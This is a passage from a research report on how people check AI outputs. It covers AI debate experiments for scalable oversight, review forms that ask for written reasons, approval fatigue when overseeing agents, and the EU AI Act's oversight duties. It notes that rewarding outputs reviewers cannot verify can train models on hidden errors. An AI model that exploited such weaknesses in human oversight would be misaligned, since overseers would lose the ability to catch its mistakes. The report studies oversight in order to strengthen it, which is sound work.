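Two experiments from 2026 used more recent systems. *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (Xu, Dahmani et al., 2026) compared people with GPT-5-mini on questions, including some about scientific knowledge, long documents and conversations in which someone might be lying. The AI was wrong and people were right on only 8.9% of the questions. Using their confidence to choose between the two answers raised accuracy only 0.4 percentage points above the AI's alone, because the AI was about as confident when it was wrong as when it was right.

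On the questions where the AI was least confident, people who saw its two most likely answers, each with a short explanation, scored 38.3%. People without help scored 28.4%, and the AI alone scored 37.7%. The method made people about as accurate as the AI, mostly by getting them to adopt its correct answers. They gained 17.4 points on questions the AI got right and 5.3 points on those it got wrong, and the smaller gain could be due to chance.

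In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) had two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 argue opposite sides. Across five versions of the experiment, 507 participants judged claims on unfamiliar scientific and technological subjects. The researchers chose participants so that about half began with a mistaken general belief about the subject. In the basic version, each participant chose between two statements, read a debate with three short turns on each side, and chose again.

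In the debate group, accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6%. Among people who instead questioned a single AI adviser, which argued for an assigned answer whether or not it was right, accuracy went from 51.3% to 48.8%. Only the debate group's change was statistically significant. However, that group started lower, and with about a hundred people in each group, the difference in final accuracy could easily be due to chance. These results are better evidence that hearing both sides can correct a mistaken belief than that it works much better than questioning one adviser.

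Debate also looks weak compared with simply copying a model's answer. The project tested five commercial models as judges, all of which it treated as weaker than the debaters. Without any debate or planted beliefs, these models picked the right statement 84% to 93% of the time. A participant who copied one of their answers would have done far better than those who read the debates. Reviewers can't do this when no trustworthy model knows the answer, which is the situation scalable oversight is meant for.

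Neither of these experiments required anyone to write structured reasons, so they test other kinds of help. Both also used short questions with known answers. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) notes that nearly all its evidence on human oversight predates AI agents that work for long periods. A reviewer of such an agent has to judge many connected steps and may see the work too late to stop it.

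### More time and other open questions

AISI asks whether giving raters more time to reflect helps or hurts training. More reflection might improve each judgement, but it means fewer judgements to train on. AISI adds that people should ideally make both very easy and very hard choices quickly. A little extra time could help a reviewer notice that a figure is for the wrong year, but another twenty minutes won't help her with a rule she can't interpret. In the GPT-4 experiment, people who did research gave a higher average probability to right answers than they had before, but mostly because they became more confident in an AI that was usually right.

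Other questions on the agenda are whether to give more weight to confident raters, whether raters should talk before they decide, and which questions they should ask the model. In early evidence from Carro and colleagues, groups who had read a debate were right 63% of the time before discussing it and 62% afterwards. Combining their separate votes worked better. Another problem on the agenda is how auditors can stay alert for a rare failure when almost all the work they see is acceptable.

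Voudouris, Roberts-Gaal and colleagues, from the institute and elsewhere, make the broader case for such studies in *AI alignment is a human problem*. They argue that AI training depends on human judgements at every stage, yet the psychology behind those judgements remains "strikingly under-examined". They name five weaknesses in human supervision: bias, disagreement about values, limited attention, difficulty reasoning about what would otherwise have happened, and a lack of the expertise needed to check AI outputs. A form might help with attention. Asking reviewers what they would expect to see if the output were wrong might help them reason about alternatives, but no set of prompts can give them expertise they lack.

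In a workshop proposal, *The Cognitive Science of AI Alignment*, some of the same researchers ask what human feedback measures in the first place. Irrelevant alternatives change people's preferences, and a number they have just seen can skew their estimates. If a reviewer's written reasons leave out these influences, as the judges' reasons did, training on those reasons will not correct the bias.

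### Prompts for a reviewer who knows less

A form can still help a reviewer find the part of a problem that she can check. With the two Scope 2 figures, she could write, "This answer is wrong if the rules require the grid figure", and then look for that requirement or ask someone about it. She should check a claim that, if false, would make the answer wrong. The company's use of renewable power is easy to confirm, but it doesn't determine which figure to report.

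Xu and colleagues tested something similar, though without written justifications. An AI broke each question into parts, and people answered the parts it was least sure of. On the low-confidence questions, this raised human accuracy by 25 points for reading long passages and 10 for factual searches, but not at all for detecting deception. The researchers think it didn't help there because the parts concerned what a conversation was about, not whether someone in it was lying. Mitchell and colleagues cite research in which experienced developers also relied on the wrong check, assuming that an agent's code was correct if it passed its tests.

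A separate field for what the reviewer could not verify would help her avoid treating a fruitless search as confirmation. For the Scope 2 case, she could write, "I confirmed the number and the year, but I don't know which method the rules require." A supervisor would learn much more from this than from "nothing found". But this depends on her noticing the gap, and a reviewer who has misunderstood the rule will leave the field blank.

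An honest entry is also of little use if the reviewer still has to accept or reject the output. She needs a third option, passing the case on, and the form may have to encourage her to use it. The participant who admitted not being close to an answer could have given each answer a probability of 50%, but still leaned towards the AI's.

Reviewers' confidence is an imperfect guide to which cases to pass on. In the human debate and discussion groups that Carro and colleagues analysed, people's judgements after reading a debate were right 61% of the time, rising to 75% when they rated their confidence at 85 or more out of 100. But only 28% of judgements met that threshold, so a manager who used it would pass on nearly three quarters of the cases and still accept a wrong judgement on one in four of the rest. In Recchia's second experiment, research made people more confident in wrong answers,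 so some of the worst cases would not be passed on. An important claim that the reviewer couldn't verify is probably a better reason to pass a case on than a general feeling of doubt.

Passing a case on only works if someone else can judge it. For the Scope 2 figure, that could be an accountant who knows the rules. Where no person knows enough, another AI could look for flaws. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) cites studies in which AI-written critiques helped people find faults in summaries and computer code, though the critiques sometimes reported problems that didn't exist. The reviewer therefore has to judge the critique as well. If she can't, and her verdict would be used to train a model, it's safer to leave the case out, because approving it could reward the model for an error she couldn't see.

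## What should the form ask, when should it ask it, and what does it cost?

Many public bodies show officials the AI's assessment and then ask them to confirm or modify it. Catalonia does this with RisCanvi, a system that estimates how likely a prisoner is to reoffend, and officials there change its assessment only 3.2% of the time. A form could instead require officials to record their own judgement before they see the AI's.

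### Judging before seeing the AI's answer

Agudo, Liberal and colleagues (2024), in *The impact of AI errors in a human-in-the-loop process*, tested this change of order in two experiments. Participants didn't write reasons in either experiment, so both tested a cognitive forcing step rather than written justification.

In the first experiment, 150 Spanish participants each judged three criminal cases. For each case they read seven witness statements that all pointed to guilt or all pointed to innocence. A pretend AI rated the probability of guilt as high or low, and in the third case its rating contradicted the witnesses. One group saw the AI's rating, confirmed or modified it, and then gave their own judgement. The other group gave their judgement first. The table shows how many people were right in the third case.

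| | Judged first | Saw the AI first |
|---|---|---|
| Own judgement | 66% | 37% |
| Answer when confirming or modifying the AI's rating | 43% | 34% |

Judging first made people's own judgements much more accurate, but most of the advantage disappeared once they saw the AI's rating, and the remaining gap could easily be due to chance. Of the 74 people who judged first, 49 were right before they saw the rating and 32 were right afterwards. Only 10 ended up agreeing with the AI, so the remaining 32 must have chosen the only other option, a medium probability of guilt. They seem to have compromised between the witnesses' evidence and the AI's rating.

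The second experiment was larger and preregistered, with 260 Spanish speakers, nine cases and clearer witness statements. The AI was wrong in three cases. In those cases, people who judged before seeing the AI's rating again gave better judgements of their own. When the witnesses pointed to innocence, for example, this group put the probability of guilt at 18 out of 100 on average, compared with 28 among people who had already seen the rating. But when they confirmed or modified the AI's ratings, 31% of them got all three cases right, compared with 30% of the other group.

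Committing to an answer therefore did little to protect it. One reason may be that both groups had read all the evidence before the AI's rating appeared, so people in either group could have formed a view by then. In the meal experiment by Buçinca and colleagues, by contrast, people without a forcing step saw the advice as soon as they saw the plate. The evidence on final decisions is mixed. Agudo and colleagues also describe an experiment by Green and Chen in which people predicted whether defendants would miss a court date or be arrested before trial. People were most accurate when they made one prediction before seeing the algorithm's assessment and another after.

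An early answer may be more useful as a record. If the reviewer's first answer differs from the AI's, the software can send the case to someone else before she moves her answer closer to the AI's. Agudo and colleagues propose, but didn't test, a similar procedure in which a person decides, the AI gives a second opinion, and an outside auditor or committee examines any disagreement. In their first experiment, this would have referred the answers of at least the 49 people who correctly judged the third case, which the AI got wrong. It would also have referred many cases in which the AI was right, because only 35% of the people who judged first were right about both of those cases.

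To answer first, the emissions reviewer has to find the figure herself, which is the work the AI was supposed to save her. This is reasonable for a few doubtful or important figures but hard to justify for all of them.

### When only rejections need reasons

Requiring reasons only for rejections makes accepting an output the quickest way to finish a review. Managers may still prefer this rule because rejections are few. With 1,000 outputs, it might mean 30 forms instead of 1,000.

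Survey researchers have long known that some people start answering "no" when they notice that "yes" brings follow-up questions. Beck and colleagues expected reviewers of AI outputs to avoid extra work in the same way, and they list having to give a justification as an example of such work. In the published version of their paper, the workers who had to type in a corrected figure did make fewer corrections and accept more wrong figures.

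Because four of the seven scored tables contained errors and accuracy didn't fall, the share of right figures that these workers rejected must have dropped by more than the share of wrong figures they rejected. Having to supply the right figure may have stopped some people from rejecting on a vague suspicion. That would be useful in an office where needless rejections are expensive, but it makes a review worse if the purpose is to catch errors, because the workers also rejected a smaller share of the wrong figures.

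Having to write a paragraph would presumably discourage rejection more than having to type a number, though Beck and colleagues didn't test that. They ask whether loan officers would behave the same way if overruling an AI's credit recommendation took extra documentation. RisCanvi already has a similar rule. According to Agudo and colleagues, an official who modifies its estimate needs another person to validate the change. That may be one reason officials so rarely modify the estimate, although they may also simply agree with it.

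Requiring reasons for acceptance too would remove the shortcut, but none of the experiments described here compared this rule with requiring reasons only for rejection. One drawback is that reviewers would write nearly all their justifications for outputs that were right anyway. Accepting would also still take less effort, even with identical fields, because a reviewer can take reasons to accept from the AI's explanation but has to find her own reasons to reject.

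Beck and colleagues suggest having one group judge whether the figures are right and another correct the ones flagged as wrong. The first group then has no reason to avoid flagging. A form can get much of the same benefit by having every reviewer copy the row label, column heading and number from the source before the decision buttons appear. Reviewers then already have the right figure, so correcting the AI takes hardly more work than accepting its answer.

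A bonus for accuracy may not make up for a badly balanced form. Beck and colleagues offered half of their workers 75 pence on top of £1.95 if they were among the most accurate 10%, but the offer made no meaningful difference. The researchers suggest that the bonus may have been too small, or that the workers were already trying as hard as they could.

The workers' attitudes to AI predicted their performance better than anything else the researchers measured. Sceptics missed fewer errors and scored higher, but they also rejected more correct figures. More than half of the scored figures were wrong, which favoured anyone inclined to reject. With an AI that is wrong 2% of the time, the same sceptics might well do worse than their trusting colleagues, so the result doesn't show that managers should hire sceptics.

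### Reasons that take seconds

Copying a column heading takes a few seconds, while writing a paragraph takes minutes. Some of the best evidence on how long it takes to give reasons comes from crowd workers, who do small online tasks for pay. In *Why Is That Relevant?*, McDonnell, Lease and colleagues (2016) had them rate how relevant web pages were to search queries and give a specific type of rationale for each rating. Across 10,000 judgements, experienced workers took almost no longer when they had to give a rationale.

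*Annotator Rationales for Labeling Tasks in Crowdsourcing* (Kutlu, McDonnell and colleagues, 2020) is by the same team and also analyses over 10,000 judgements, so the two papers are probably not independent. It repeats the finding about time and also reports that rationales made the judgements more reliable.

These studies tested written reasons, but the workers had no AI suggestion to accept or reject. Relevance is also partly a matter of opinion, so more reliable ratings don't necessarily mean that workers catch more errors. Writing reasons added little time only for experienced workers. Practice could make people faster at finding the evidence or just at producing a phrase that the form will accept. A manager who sees completion times fall can't tell which has happened without checking the decisions.

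Two other systems showed workers' reasons to people who disagreed with them. *Cicero* (Chen, Bragg and colleagues, 2018) describes the earlier one, MicroTalk, by Drapeau and colleagues. Workers answered a question, justified their answer, read another worker's argument for the opposite answer, and could then change their own. The task was to decide whether a sentence supported a claim, such as that a person had lived in a certain place. MicroTalk raised the average worker's accuracy by 6.8 percentage points.

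Cicero, the newer system, paired workers who had given different answers and let them argue in a live chat that opened with their written justifications. Accuracy rose by 16.7 points on the same kind of task, and from 66.7% to 98.8% in a word-association game with many possible answers.

These gains are large, but they don't show that writing reasons helps by itself, because people in both systems also saw an argument against their answer, which a reviewer filling in a form alone would not. Live discussion also takes more of reviewers' time, since two people have to be online at once and one often has to wait for the other. It would suit the few cases in which two reviewers disagree.

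In Cicero's pilot tests, workers convinced their partners more often when they referred to the task's guidelines, but they did so inconsistently, which caused confusion. The researchers rewrote the guidelines as five rules with short names, and workers then cited them more consistently. A form could list rules in the same way, which might help with the emissions figures. One of Beck's tables depended on the difference between grid-based and contract-based Scope 2 emissions, and only 21% of workers recognised that the AI's figure was technically right.

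The researchers also tried recruiting only workers whose justifications scored as more complex on a readability formula. This had limited effect and left them with far fewer workers. A supervisor shouldn't assume that the reviewer who writes the most complex sentences is the most careful.

### Letting a language model write the reasons

A language model can draft a justification in a second or two, and a reviewer who uses that draft skips the thinking that the form was meant to prompt. In Liu's study, judges became more biased when someone else supplied their reasons.

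A large experiment on academic peer review is relevant to this question but doesn't answer it. Peer reviewers write reasons for recommending that a conference accept or reject a paper. In *Use and Effects of LLMs in Peer Review*, Kim, Deng and colleagues (2026) studied ICML 2026, a machine-learning conference that received 24,661 papers. They randomly assigned some of the papers and reviewers to one of two policies. The first banned language models. The second let reviewers use them to understand a paper and polish their own writing, but not to judge the paper or draft the review.

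The policies made almost no difference to decisions. Acceptance rates were 27.0% and 26.5%, and scores and reviewers' confidence were nearly identical. Where the policy allowed some help from language models, reviews were 5.5% to 7% longer, and the senior academics who supervised the reviewers rated them 0.08 points higher on a scale from −2.5 to 2.5.

Kim and colleagues didn't measure how many errors the reviewers found, and neither policy allowed a model to draft a review. The experiment therefore can't show whether AI-drafted justifications make reviewers worse at catching errors. It does show that reasons can be longer and rated slightly better even when the decisions are the same.

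It also shows that a ban is hard to enforce. In an anonymous survey afterwards, 22.5% of the reviewers under the ban admitted to using a language model, and 36.5% of those under the looser policy admitted to at least one use that it prohibited. Many of them blamed their workload or said they were unsure what was allowed. People who check AI outputs all day have the same pressures, so a manager should expect them to have a model write some of the forms even if the rules forbid it.

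Even reviewers who write their own reasons can miss a flaw. Kim and colleagues cite an earlier test at a machine-learning conference in which researchers inserted a flaw into a paper, and only one of 79 human reviews identified it. No group judged the paper without writing, so we can't tell whether writing helped.

Asking for details from the source makes it harder to copy the AI's explanation, but a model that can read the source could still fill in "Scope 2 row, 2019 column" correctly. That might be a useful second check, although the form would no longer show that a person had looked at the source. As a compromise, the reviewer could select the relevant cell in the table herself and let a model tidy her wording afterwards. This is also untested.

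### Fifty hours for three errors

Requiring a form for every output can take more time than it is worth. In an invented example, a company has 1,000 AI outputs to review, of which 20 are wrong. Its reviewers normally catch 40% of the errors, but they catch 55% with a form that adds three minutes per output. The company could use the form on every output, or only on 100 that were flagged by some warning sign and contain 10 of the 20 errors.

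| | All 1,000 outputs | 100 flagged outputs |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong outputs | 20 | 10 |
| Extra time | 50 hours | 5 hours |
| Errors caught without the form | 8 | 4 |
| Errors caught with the form | 11 | 5.5 |
| Extra errors caught | 3 | 1.5 |
| Hours for each extra error | 16.7 | 3.3 |

If t is the extra time per output, p the share of outputs that are wrong, and g the gain in the share of errors caught, then each extra error costs

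t / (p × g).

If reviewers fill in the form for all 1,000 outputs, each extra error caught takes 3 minutes divided by 0.02 × 0.15, or 1,000 minutes. Among the flagged outputs p is 0.10, so the time falls to 200 minutes. As the AI improves, p falls and each extra error takes longer to catch. Almost 17 hours might be reasonable for catching a wrong drug dose but far too long for a typing mistake in an internal memo.

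This calculation leaves out false alarms. If the form also made reviewers reject one more correct output in every hundred, using it on everything would add about ten wrong rejections, and using it only on the flagged group would add about one. The 15-point gain is also a guess, because none of the experiments so far provides that figure for a form.

The quicker plan depends on how well the flag picks out errors. A hundred outputs chosen at random would contain only about two errors, and each extra one caught would again take 16.7 hours. The AI's own confidence may not be a good flag, because it was a poor guide to which answers were wrong in the experiments by Xu and colleagues and by Zhu and colleagues. For emissions figures, a company could flag tables that give two Scope 2 figures, or figures that differ sharply from the previous year's. It should also monitor the 900 unflagged outputs,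 because they contain the other ten errors and reviewers may start to treat a missing flag as a sign that an output is safe.

A company could instead use the time for a second reviewer. Beck's workers took about 48 seconds over each of the later tables. At that speed, a second reviewer could check all 1,000 outputs in about 13 hours. If she caught 40% of the 12 errors that the first reviewer missed, she would find nearly five more errors, a bigger gain than the form's in about a quarter of the time. In practice she would find fewer, because people tend to miss the same difficult errors. But a company considering a form for every output should compare it with this simpler option.

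### Hundreds of approvals a day

AI agents make the problem of volume worse because they ask for permission repeatedly as they work. Mitchell and colleagues describe "approval fatigue", in which users stop paying close attention to what they approve. Someone who gets 200 requests a day and spends three minutes justifying each answer would need ten hours. She would probably paste the same sentence, such as "Reviewed, no issues found", into every form instead.

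Boilerplate like this is worse than a bare click in one respect, because anyone who reads the log later will think a person considered each request. Beck and colleagues note that their ten-table task may have been too short to reveal fatigue, and that supplying corrections might burden people more in a longer task. The same is probably true of giving reasons.

A form makes more sense for the few actions that are hard or impossible to undo, such as deleting files, sending money or making private data public. Asking for one justification of the agent's whole plan would save more time, but a reviewer could examine the plan carefully and still miss a step where the agent departed from it. Mitchell and colleagues cite research in which experienced developers treated an agent's plan as a reliable guide to what it would do.

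Mitchell and colleagues also recommend rotating the people who oversee agents and training them to recognise fatigue. Beck and colleagues suggest placing deliberately wrong items throughout a task to see whether people notice them. A manager could do the same with a review form to measure how often reviewers catch mistakes, since searching their answers for repeated sentences would measure only how often they vary their wording.

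### What European law requires

Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act requires people to oversee high-risk AI systems. Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026) explain in *Keeping an Eye on AI* that this oversight is meant to reduce the risks that technical safeguards can't remove. According to Mitchell and colleagues, overseers must be able to watch for anomalies, stay alert to automation bias and overreliance, interpret the system's outputs, override or disregard those outputs, and intervene.

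Nothing on that list requires reviewers to write down their reasons. A company could use a form to help staff stay alert to automation bias, but it could also use a warning, a second reviewer or planted errors. Mitchell and colleagues complain that such rules contain little about whether people can realistically do all this at each decision.

These duties don't apply yet. The EU's Digital Omnibus, a law that amends the AI Act, entered into force on 27 July 2026. According to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026), it moved the duties for high-risk systems to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028. Companies therefore have time to test whether a form works before relying on it as evidence of compliance.

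Gaube and colleagues judge oversight by whether it makes harm less likely and less severe. By that standard, completed forms are not evidence of better oversight unless reviewers also stop more errors. The forms could still help with what they call systemic oversight, in which people look at many outputs together and then change or retrain the system. If reviewers note on forty forms in a month that the AI used a figure from the wrong year, the company can ask its developers to fix how the AI reads column headings, which would do more good than catching the errors one at a time.

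### A sample form

The form below is for the opening case, in which a figure came from the wrong year. None of the experiments described here tested the whole form.

| Prompt | What the reviewer might write | Support |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Before you see the AI's figure, what figure do you find? | 3,980 | Mixed. It improved people's first judgements in Agudo and colleagues' experiments, but not reliably their answers after they saw the AI's |
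| 2. Copy the row label, column heading and number from the source. | Scope 2, 2020, 3,980 | Indirect. People judged AI answers better when they had sources to check |
| 3. If the AI's figure were wrong, what would the source show? Did you look for it? | 4,310 under another year. Yes, it is under 2019 | Indirect, from doctors' structured reflection and research on counterexamples. Asking Swedish judges for reasons on both sides had little effect |
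| 4. Which rule decides this case? | "Whole company" rule, because the table also lists single sites | Weak. Named rules helped workers to argue in Cicero, which didn't test them on a form |
| 5. What could you not check? | Nothing | An argument only, from people who took a fruitless search as confirmation |
| 6. Accept, correct or pass on? | Correct to 3,980 | Indirect. Beck and colleagues found that people rejected less when rejecting took more work |

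The first prompt has to appear on a separate screen before the AI's figure, because it's useless once the figure is visible. The software should then lock the reviewer's first answer, so that any disagreement with the AI stays on record. If a supervisor will read the form, the reviewer should know this before she starts, but preferably shouldn't know what the supervisor thinks of the AI.

The "pass on" option belongs next to the fifth prompt, and passing a case on mustn't take more work than accepting it.

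Six fields are too many for routine outputs, where the second and sixth prompts are probably enough. These two take the least writing and apply equally to every decision, and copying the column heading is the step most likely to reveal a figure from the wrong year. The full form is better kept for flagged outputs and those where a missed error would have serious consequences.
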